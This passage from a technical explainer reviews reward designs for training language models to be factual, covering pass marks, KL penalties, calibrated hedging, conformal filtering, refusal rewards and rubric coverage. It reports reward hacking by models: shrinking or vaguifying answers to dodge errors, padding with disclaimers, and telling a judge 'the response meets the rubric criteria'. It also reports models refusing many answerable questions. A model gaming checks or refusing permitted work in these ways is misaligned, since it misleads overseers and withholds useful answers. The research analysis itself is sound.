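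Real mistakes make passes even rarer. Suppose 95% of a model's claims are right, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and catches 90% of false ones. A 30-claim answer then passes 5.4% of the time, so 64% of groups of eight answers contain no pass and provide no training signal for GRPO. If only 90% of the model's claims are right, 90% of groups contain no pass.

A proportional reward is less affected by noise, but how much less depends on how good the answers already are. With the same checker, distinguishing a flawless 30-claim answer from one with a single error takes only about 30% more comparisons under the pass mark than under precision. Distinguishing an answer with five errors from one with six is almost impossible under the pass mark, because both practically always score 0. A pass mark therefore suits short answers and models that are already nearly right. It gives a poor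 model almost no credit for improving, unless the model improves by making fewer claims.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In Song and colleagues' test, search results supported 55% of claims and contradicted only 2.8%. Assuming claims pass independently at those rates, a 30-claim answer would pass about once in 60 million attempts if every claim needed support, but 42% of the time if claims only had to avoid contradiction. The second rule lets through far more claims that are true but obscure, and also more invented claims that no document refutes.

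### Requiring support for every claim

Researchers at Xiaomi and Peking University used the stricter test in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward for a long answer is

(1 if every claim has support, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

The density penalty is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some and 0 for one with a lot. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, which would have kept the models close to their starting point.

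OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers against reference documents. Its instructions were to use no outside knowledge and to mark a sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt backed it. On some questions, the model in training could read the document. On the others, which the team adapted from a quiz collection, only the judge could read the documents, so a whole answer would fail if it included a true fact that they left out.

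The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in two versions of the training. In one, the reward did not depend on the reasoning the model writes before its answer. In the other, the model also summarized its reasoning, and the judge checked the summary. FACTS Grounding is a benchmark that requires answers to be based on a supplied document. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Prompts | Version | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
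|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| | reasoning ignored | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| | summary checked | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |
| FActScore | before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| | reasoning ignored | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| | summary checked | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| FACTS Grounding | before training | 8.5 | 83.6% | 7.1 |
| | reasoning ignored | 4.5 | 92.6% | 4.2 |
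| | summary checked | 4.2 | 93.1% | 3.9 |

On LongFact, the version that ignored the reasoning removed almost ten correct claims per answer to eliminate about two wrong ones. On the FActScore biographies, where most of the untrained model's claims were false, the version with the checked summary halved the number of claims and still made more correct ones than before training. Each benchmark had only 100 prompts, and the trained model declined about 30% of the FActScore prompts, which lowers its average number of claims.

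MiMo's answers shrank less on LongFact, from 23.3 claims to 15.9, and their precision rose from 84.7% to about 91%.

The density penalty was evidently too weak to keep answers long, probably because each added claim is another chance of an error. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true and getting past the judge. A bare five-claim answer then has an expected reward of 0.77 − 0.2 = 0.57, after the 0.2 density penalty. A ten-claim answer has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.60, if the judge considers it rich enough to avoid the penalty. A 30-claim answer's expected reward is only 0.21, so the penalty is too small to make an answer that long worthwhile.

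### Trying to restore the detail

The Xiaomi researchers tried two replacements for the density penalty. The first was a bonus for answers that a language model, instructed to ignore accuracy, judged more informative than the untrained model's. The bonus didn't raise the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge rated the short, accurate ones higher despite its instructions.

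The second replacement scored the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. Answers got longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three benchmarks. This bonus counts false claims as well as true ones, so an answer that has failed the main test can regain points with claims of either kind.

The researchers also tried rewarding the share of supported claims instead of using a pass mark. This proportional reward gave a marginally higher share of correct claims and little advantage in error-free answers, especially on FActScore prompts. They considered the difference too small to pursue. This suggests that the pass mark does not explain most of the study's results.

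A year later, much of the same team compared several rewards in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They used Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning. One of the rewards was given only to answers with no errors. In early runs with this reward, the distilled Llama model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, because short answers contain fewer sentences that can be wrong. The team then gave very short answers a fixed penalty.

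Even with that safeguard, the pass mark cut the average answer from 16.0 claims to 11.7 on Qwen and from 19.4 to about 9 on the DeepSeek model. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41% on Qwen and to about 50% on the DeepSeek model. Qwen also became worse at creative writing, which has little to do with facts. Its win rate against a fixed opponent on creative-writing prompts fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

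Wang and colleagues also measured how much of a list of key points each answer covered. On Qwen, coverage fell from 46% to 33%. About 70% of that fall comes from biographies written from memory. Coverage on these fell sharply under every reward, including one that rewarded only coverage, so something other than the pass mark probably caused that part of the fall.

Adding bonuses for detail and relevance, modelled on Meta's, brought Qwen back up to 19.9 claims but left the DeepSeek model at about 9.

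### Penalizing only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used the less strict test. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO and kept a KL penalty.

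The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, the team used the chatbot's original answer to search the web and stored up to ten pages. During training, the checker (Qwen3-32B) received the new answer with the eight most relevant passages and gave one verdict on the whole answer. Skipping claim extraction made training two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward, and it removes one source of noise. But eight passages can't cover everything a long answer might contain. The checker was instructed to accept any statement that the passages don't mention and not to count omissions as errors, so an answer on a different subject would presumably pass.

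The team compared this reward with a proportional one based on VeriScore, as in Meta's study. The table gives the share of claims that the evidence didn't support, for biographies alone and as an average across biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about people, places and other things. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent.

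| Model and reward | Unsupported, biographies | Unsupported, both sets | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 76.2% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Contradiction pass mark | 45.8% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 81.9% | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| VeriScore | 61.1% | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| Contradiction pass mark | 46.5% | 37.7% | 43.0% |

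(The paper's introduction quotes the 76.2% for biographies as its long-form baseline, while the results section uses the average, 61.9%.)

The evaluation counts only supported claims as correct, so the model did more than learn to make claims that nobody could refute. On biographies, the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong.

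Under the error-free reward, the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 22.8% under the VeriScore reward. The smaller model's win rate rose by 3% under the error-free reward and fell by 8% under VeriScore. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model wrote vaguer answers and added correct but irrelevant facts. As described, their version of the VeriScore reward appears to lack the relevance term that kept Meta's model on topic, so the comparison may make proportional rewards in general look worse than they are.

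Early stopping further complicates the comparison. The team's rule was to stop training once a checkpoint had lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which should limit the losses in the reported results. Yet the larger VeriScore model lost more than 20% on AlpacaEval, even though the team stopped training it after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000.

Some further runs changed the reward but kept other parts of the method. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict, the model wrote less relevant facts and its AlpacaEval score fell. A reward of 1 for any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 also hurt quality. Neither checking only for contradictions nor using a score with two values is therefore enough by itself. No run used a pass mark that required support for every claim, which is the reward that would connect this study with Xiaomi's.

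### A rerun with much smaller effects

Luo and colleagues compared the contradiction pass mark with a VeriScore reward on five models. The average F1 at K never differed by more than 0.7 points between the two. On the three Qwen models, training with the pass mark changed this score by at most one point from its starting value.

The biography results are the hardest to reconcile with the original result. In the rerun, Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues' figures imply a rise from about 24% to 54%. Luo and colleagues ran it as a baseline for a competing method, so they may have tuned it less carefully. Still, for the results to differ this much, the reward's effect must depend heavily on details of the set-up.

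Their Llama models became more informative. With the pass mark, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0% while its precision stayed at about 63%. Some of the increase may come from Llama's preliminary training, which taught it to reason before answering. But an all-or-nothing reward doesn't always make answers shorter.

### Why one model shrank and the other didn't

The KL penalty has the best evidence behind it. In theory, the ideal result of training with such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

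(its probability before training) × e^(reward/β)

With β at 0.003, training multiplies the probability of a passing answer relative to a failing one by e³³³. Failing answers then almost never appear, and passing ones keep their old proportions. Suppose a model writes a flawless 30-claim answer nine times in ten and a flawless five-claim answer otherwise, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. After training, 71% of the answers are still long. Without the penalty, the old proportions are not preserved, and a model that can control only its length does best by always writing five claims.

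A real model can't tell in advance which of its long answers the checker will reject, so the filter is only an ideal. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, at β = 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, which it didn't do at 0.003. The model was presumably the 4B one, since the main run of the 8B model used 0.001. The reward was the same at both settings, so a contradiction test alone doesn't keep answers detailed.

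A more lenient judge may make answers shrink less, though. In the later study by Wang and colleagues, the judge had to find support in the document if the prompt included one, but could otherwise use its own knowledge. Qwen3-4B's answers shrank from 9.5 claims to 4.6 on FACTS Grounding, which supplies a document, but only from about 23 to 20 on LongFact, which doesn't. In the earlier Xiaomi study, which used a stricter judge, the same model's LongFact answers lost half their claims. This fits the idea that false alarms make answers shrink, but the two studies also differ in their prompts and their penalties for brevity. The DeepSeek model's LongFact answers lost about 40% of their claims even with the more lenient judge.

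Part of the contrast comes from the choice of prompts. Chen and colleagues counted correct claims on biographies, where about 71% of the original claims were wrong. A model can drop half of those claims without losing any correct ones, but on LongFact, where Qwen3-4B started at 90% correct, halving the answers means losing correct claims. On biographies alone, the two studies' results look much more alike, at least for the Xiaomi version with the checked summary. Nobody has shown that the contradiction reward preserves detail on questions the model already answers well.

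Model size could matter too. The claim counts from Chen and colleagues appear to come from the 8B model, and a model that knows more can say more without making an error. The Xiaomi training also included short questions with a small reward for declining to answer, which may have made the model more cautious in all its answers.

Four runs of Qwen3-4B, the model both teams used, would settle much of the question. Two runs would reward an answer only if every claim is supported, and the other two would reward an answer if no claim is contradicted. One run of each pair would have a KL penalty. All four would use the same prompts, documents, judge and number of steps, and none would have a density penalty or a reward for declining. The researchers would count supported claims on both LongFact and biographies at several points in training.

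If the penalty protects detail, both runs with it should keep their correct LongFact claims, and if the contradiction test protects detail, both runs that use that test should keep theirs. Comparing the checkpoint that an early-stopping rule would pick with the last one from the same run would show how much the rule contributes. Repeating the runs on Qwen3-8B would test the effect of model size. The weak-penalty result suggests that answers would get shorter in the contradiction run without a penalty. The run that requires support and has a penalty is harder to predict, because the penalty would have to keep answers at full length even though the checker rejects most of them.

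## Hedged claims, vague claims and refusals

A model that isn't sure when Tylenol went on sale can avoid making an unsupported claim by leaving out the date, giving a vaguer one, giving a year but saying it's unsure, or refusing the whole question. A reader would find these answers very different, but a scorer that only counts supported and unsupported claims often can't distinguish them.

### One date, four ways out

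The table starts from the long paracetamol answer, which has six supported claims out of eight, and changes only how the model handles the Tylenol date. The extractor keeps only verifiable claims, as VeriScore's does.

| What the model does | What it writes | Effect on the count | Precision | F1 at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the year | "Tylenol went on sale in 1965." | an error | 0.75 | 0.67 |
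| Leaves it out | nothing | vanishes from T | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Makes it vaguer | "Tylenol went on sale in the mid-twentieth century." | supported | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Adds a doubt | "I think Tylenol went on sale in 1965." | an error, or vanishes from T | 0.75 or 0.86 | 0.67 or 0.71 |
| Refuses the question | "I can't answer questions about medicines." | no claims at all | undefined | 0 |

The vaguer date scores highest under both rules. If one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as likely to be true, so replacing a specific claim with a vaguer one that it implies can't lower the expected score, as long as the extractor still counts one claim. This also holds for fixed penalties and all-or-nothing scores. Core gives a model some reason to be specific, because vague claims are less surprising and so get less weight. A list of expected facts does too, since "mid-twentieth century"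 wouldn't match "1955".

Being vague about the subject of a claim can lower a model's score, whereas being vague about a date can raise it. In VeriScore's human study, Song and colleagues give "Martha had passed away" as an example of a claim too general to verify, because nobody could tell which Martha it meant. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported.

VeriScore's treatment of hedged sentences is hard to predict. Its extractor is instructed to skip opinions, advice and hypotheticals, such as statements with "would be", but the instructions don't mention "probably" or "I think". An extractor might skip "I think Tylenol went on sale in 1965" as an opinion, or it might drop "I think" and keep the false claim, which then counts as an error.

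Neither way of handling hedged claims rewards a model for being honest about its doubt. If the extractor removes the hedge and keeps the claim, the model gets the same score as if it had expressed no doubt. If the extractor skips the whole sentence, the model can avoid the penalty for a false claim by adding "I think", though it also loses the credit when the claim is true.

Scoring methods also treat refusals differently. F1 at K gives a refusal 0, FActScore leaves it out of the average, and a pass mark with no safeguards gives it full marks.

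### When a hedge is honest

A hedge is honest if it matches the model's real uncertainty. If the model states the six correct claims about paracetamol without hedging and marks the dose and the Tylenol date as doubtful, the reader knows which two to look up. If it instead puts "reportedly" in front of all eight, the reader is no better off than with no hedges, even though the model has technically asserted none of them.

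Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims marked "70% sure" are right. Calibration alone doesn't make a hedge useful. A model that is right three quarters of the time could write "75% sure" after every claim and be perfectly calibrated, but readers couldn't use those labels to tell which claims are more likely to be true.

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. One such rule, the Brier score, charges a penalty of (q − z)² for each claim, where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

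(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. The rule also favors a model that can distinguish its good claims from its bad ones. On the eight paracetamol claims, stating everything with certainty costs an average of 0.25. Marking everything as 75% sure costs 0.19. Marking the six true claims as 95% sure and the two false ones as 30% sure costs only 0.02.

But a model that chooses its own claims can lower its average penalty by padding its answer with obvious truths, because the second term, p(1 − p), is zero for claims that are certainly true or certainly false. It can also pad with obvious falsehoods, since "There is a 0% chance that paracetamol is a kind of bicycle" is perfectly calibrated and adds no penalty. To prevent this, someone other than the model has to choose the claims it assigns confidence to.

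### Scoring what the reader can predict

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by scoring a reader's predictions. The model writes a paragraph on a topic without seeing the question the reader will have to answer. The reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. The reward is about −0.3 if that probability is 75% and about −3 if it is 5%. A confident mistake therefore lowers the reward much more than a wrong answer presented as a guess, and irrelevant facts don't raise it.

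Training started from Llama 2 7B and had two stages. In the first, Llama wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and a stronger model merged them into one summary with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would name Alt-J with high confidence and mention Blur as an unlikely possibility. Llama then learned to imitate these summaries.

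In the second stage, Band and colleagues trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. Human readers would have been too slow, so one small model listed the possible answers in each paragraph and another estimated their probabilities. These estimates didn't automatically add up to 100%, so the model being trained could have earned reward by sounding certain of several rival answers. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward when the total wasn't 100%.

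They compared the new model with one trained by reinforcement learning only to include the correct answer. The new model was about as accurate or better, and the probabilities its readers assigned matched the facts much more closely. This held for human readers on TriviaQA and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Its calibration was also comparable to that of GPT-4-based methods, which were far more accurate, so a model can evidently know much less than another and still be equally good at indicating what it doesn't know.

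Band and colleagues also tested the model claim by claim on 500 biographies, a kind of text it had never trained on. They converted phrases such as "fairly sure" into probabilities using a study of how people interpret them. This solves the extractor's problem with "I think", because the hedge becomes a number the scorer can check.

One example is Rory Byrne, a South African who designed Formula One cars for Benetton and Ferrari. The model trained for accuracy describes him as British and places him at Williams for years, without expressing any doubt. The calibrated model assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% to the claim that he worked for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus. Its answer leaves open whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. It assigns 90% to the claim that he has won design awards including the Loeb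 Award, a name better known from business journalism. Its only claim made with certainty is that he has had a profound impact on Formula One cars.

That last claim is safe because it is vague, and this seems to be common. On biographies, the model given only the first stage of training made a higher share of correct claims than the model trained for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this surprising result to the first-stage model making more claims that were less precise but still correct. So even training meant to produce honest confidence can raise claim-level accuracy partly by making claims vaguer.

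### Doubt in the reasoning, not in the answer

In Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware generation, labels in the model's reasoning mark doubt about individual steps. When GPT-5 edited the training answers, it could omit or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step but had to state the rest without hedging. The answer can therefore become shorter, vaguer or more hedged, and someone who reads only the answer won't see the labels.

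The table compares the method with a baseline that trains models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. The scores are averages over five sets of prompts.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 at K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Calibration-aware | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
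| Abstention | 47.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| Calibration-aware | 72.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 |

Abstaining should make the remaining answers more accurate, so the sharp fall in precision suggests that the scorer counted each refusal as zero. Under FActScore's convention, which leaves refusals out of the average, the baseline might have scored quite well. The low scores still show that refusing a whole question omits many claims the model could have made safely.

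The labels account for much of the improvement. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the edited answers without labels in the reasoning, its average F1 at K rose by about 2 points, compared with 5.6 with the labels. They also changed labels at random after the model had written them. Relabeling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter, so the labels do affect what the model includes.

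However, the best results came from calling a step "reliable" when VeriScore supported as few as 40% to 50% of its claims.

Recall may also fail to reflect a loss of detail. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, while recall fell by only one point. If the number of supported claims fell in proportion to length, more than half of them disappeared. The shorter answers may instead make more claims per sentence. But recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims, so a model that used to make far more than K can drop many of them without lowering its recall.

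### Removing claims until the rest is safe

The methods so far reduce errors but don't guarantee a particular error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that lets a developer choose how often an answer must be free of errors, such as 80% of the time, and removes doubtful claims until the answers meet that target.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The most promising scoring method was to have GPT-4 write five more answers and count how many made the same claim. The developer then deletes claims that score below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, people first check the claims in a set of calibration answers. For each of these answers, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. An answer with a high-scoring false claim needs a high cut-off,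 and an answer with no false claims needs none.

If α is the share of answers that may contain an error and n is the number of calibration answers, the developer ranks their safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks number

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the method uses the 41st-lowest safe cut-off. The safe cut-off for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of 51 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or 80.4%. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make the method delete more true claims.

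The theory also covers weakening a claim instead of deleting it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is safer than naming Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, because it is true if he was born anywhere in the state. The version that Mohri and Hashimoto tested only deletes claims.

The method was tested on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, it raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to 80% but removed about half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth. It removed the most claims where the model made the most errors.

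One biography prompt asked about John Estes, and GPT-4 listed four people of that name, including a Texas politician and a screenwriter. Filtering left only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his years of birth and death. The filtered answer is useful only if the user wanted the musician.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It is an average over questions, so error-free answers could be much rarer than 80% for obscure people if they are correspondingly more common for famous ones.
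- It is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on half of their 50 prompts and tested on the other half, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points.
- They counted subjective claims as correct, so a remark about someone's profound impact would pass.
- An empty answer counts as error-free.

Deleting claims can also break an argument. If the filter removes a doubtful step from a proof, a later step may lose its justification. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by filtering for claims that are both factual and coherent.

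### Weakening claims instead

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) puts the idea of weakening claims into practice. In its example, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly stated in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first" pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Deleting the claim would have avoided the error, but saying only that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would also have avoided it and still told the reader something.

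The model states its confidence in each claim of its answer. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes less specific versions, states its confidence in each, and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none qualifies, it drops the claim. For example, the model might assign 40% confidence to the claim that Tylenol went on sale in 1965, 60% to the 1960s, and 90% to the mid-twentieth century. With a threshold of 85%, it would keep "the mid-twentieth century".

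To measure how much information the answer loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how much each claim contains. A claim contains more information if it fits fewer people or things, so "born in London" contains more than "born in England". Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains. They then plot the share of wrong claims against coverage for different thresholds and compare the areas under the curves.

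Across five models and two benchmarks, weakening claims gave a better trade-off than deleting them, with an area up to 36% smaller. Weakening also beat six other methods, including having the model revise its own answer. It seems the better choice if the model has to avoid a claim.

A score can favor a specific claim over a vague one only if it measures how much information each contains. Precision and F1 at K give a correct claim the same credit whether it dates an event to "the mid-twentieth century" or to 1955, so training on either score would not reward a model for making the most specific claim it safely can.

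### Refusing the question

The simplest way to score a refusal is to give it a value between those of a correct answer and a wrong one. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on short factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Applied claim by claim, this would be the fixed penalty with L = 1, since a claim the model leaves out also earns 0.

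In GRPO, the middle value, given to refusals, lets the model learn from hard questions. If a group contains only a refusal and a wrong answer, a two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing. The three-way reward puts the refusal above the group's average. If the group also contains two correct answers, the refusal falls below average, so the model learns to answer.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for refusing. If the reward for refusing is r, answering has a higher average reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows this threshold next to the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

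| Reward for refusing | Break-even | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as wrong) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results match the algebra surprisingly well. Raising the reward for refusing from 0 to 0.5 increased refusals by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. On balance, then, about 63% of the extra refusals replaced correct answers, as we would expect if the model had started to refuse questions it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

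A neutral reward can still lead a model to refuse many questions. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of MuSiQue questions, which require several steps of reasoning. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Most users would probably accept that trade, though not those who could easily check a guess.

Refusals are harder to score when a prompt calls for a long answer, because a model can usually state at least some facts about the topic. After the Xiaomi training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of FActScore prompts, though it could probably have said something true about many of the people it was asked about.

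FACTS Grounding, the benchmark of answers based on a supplied document, handles refusals with an eligibility check. Language-model judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't adequately address the user's request, and it counts as a failure however accurate it is. This should catch outright refusals and answers like the one about Leon Wildes that Chen and colleagues saw, which turned into a lecture on immigration law. But the check is pass or fail, so an answer just informative enough to pass gets the same credit as a thorough one.

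### Does training make models hedge?

There is much less evidence on whether training on claim-level rewards makes answers vaguer or more hedged than on whether it makes them shorter. Training studies routinely publish the number of claims per answer, but counts of hedging phrases or measurements of specificity before and after such training are hard to find. The University of Washington team found that its VeriScore-trained model wrote vaguer answers, and the Meta team noticed more general statements when it rewarded detail. Both observations hint at an effect on vagueness but provide little evidence about hedging.

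Published claim counts may hide some hedging. If the extractor skips "I think Tylenol went on sale in 1965", the number of claims falls by one, as it would if the model had deleted the sentence. In Lin and colleagues' study, training on precision made some answers longer while the number of claims fell. Hedged sentences would produce that pattern, but so would advice, opinions or wordiness.

Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by taking answers to the same prompts from before and after training, having people mark each claim as flat or hedged, and checking every claim, including those the extractor skips. If the trained model hedges more, training has made it more candid if its hedged claims are wrong much more often than its flat ones, but has taught it to evade if both kinds are wrong equally often. Goren and colleagues' measure of information could show whether the claims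 have also become vaguer.

Some developers already treat hedging as a form of reward hacking. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, counts "possibly" or "A or B" as an error when the image settles the matter. It also multiplies the reward by

e^(−c × excess)

where the excess is the number of such phrases beyond a free allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the severity. If c were 0.1, for example, three phrases too many would cut the reward by 26%.

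This penalty makes sense for captions because the model is given the image. If the image clearly shows three chairs, "three or four chairs" is an avoidable hedge. But a model answering from memory may not have learned a fact that a web search would settle, such as when Tylenol went on sale. Penalizing the word "probably" in that case would train the model to sound sure when it isn't.

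## Training on coverage, and rewards that combine it with precision

Training a model on precision can make it leave out useful facts, while training it on coverage can make it fill answers with anything that might earn a point.

The usual coverage reward scores an answer against a rubric, as HealthBench does, but without negative points:

coverage = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

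On the earlier paracetamol rubric, the correct dose earns 10 points and the warnings about liver damage and cold remedies earn 5 each. The long paracetamol answer has both warnings but the wrong dose, so its coverage is 10/20, or 0.5. If the model adds the right dose and leaves the wrong one in, a checker that looks only for the right dose will raise the coverage to 1.

When every criterion asks for something to be present, no extra sentence can lower the score, so the break-even probability for another claim is zero. Coverage is then a form of recall. *LongRLVR* (2026) trains models to pick out the relevant passages of a long text. It doesn't reward recall alone, because the model could then get full recall by picking every passage.

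A rubric can also contain criteria that forbid things, but most rubrics give them little weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer can go wrong.

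### Checker errors and gaps in the rubric

A model's coverage can rise without its answers improving, either because the checker gives undeserved credit or because the rubric omits what got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes with two comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies served as the reference.

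To measure checker errors, the panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At regular points in training, the researchers took the criteria that the checker had started to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement, or crediting a statement that the answer only implied.

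A model can also get a higher score from a judge by claiming that its answer meets the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one baseline first learned to imitate answers from a teacher that could see the rubric, then trained on coverage. By the end of training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for phrases such as "The response meets the rubric criteria." One of these answers, which also claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, got full marks. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

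To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong checker to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

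| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

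The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. The judges' instructions based that rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so an answer that nearly tripled in length at the same error rate would lose points. In a related analysis, answers that met more presence criteria than other answers to the same prompt tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The distinction may not matter much to a patient, since more false claims mean more chances to be misled.

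On HealthBench questions, the same model's answers grew by only 1.7 times and overall quality fell by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also point out that they trained each configuration only once and that their evidence on the cause is correlational.

### Is the weighted sum at fault?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation. When a reward adds up points, a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easier material. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each question and "appropriateness" with separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900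 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and looked at how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Cutting the answers' length by 42% barely improved appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all its criteria, recovered a third of the loss. The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8, which recovered less than half of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once, without grouping, recovered nearly as much.

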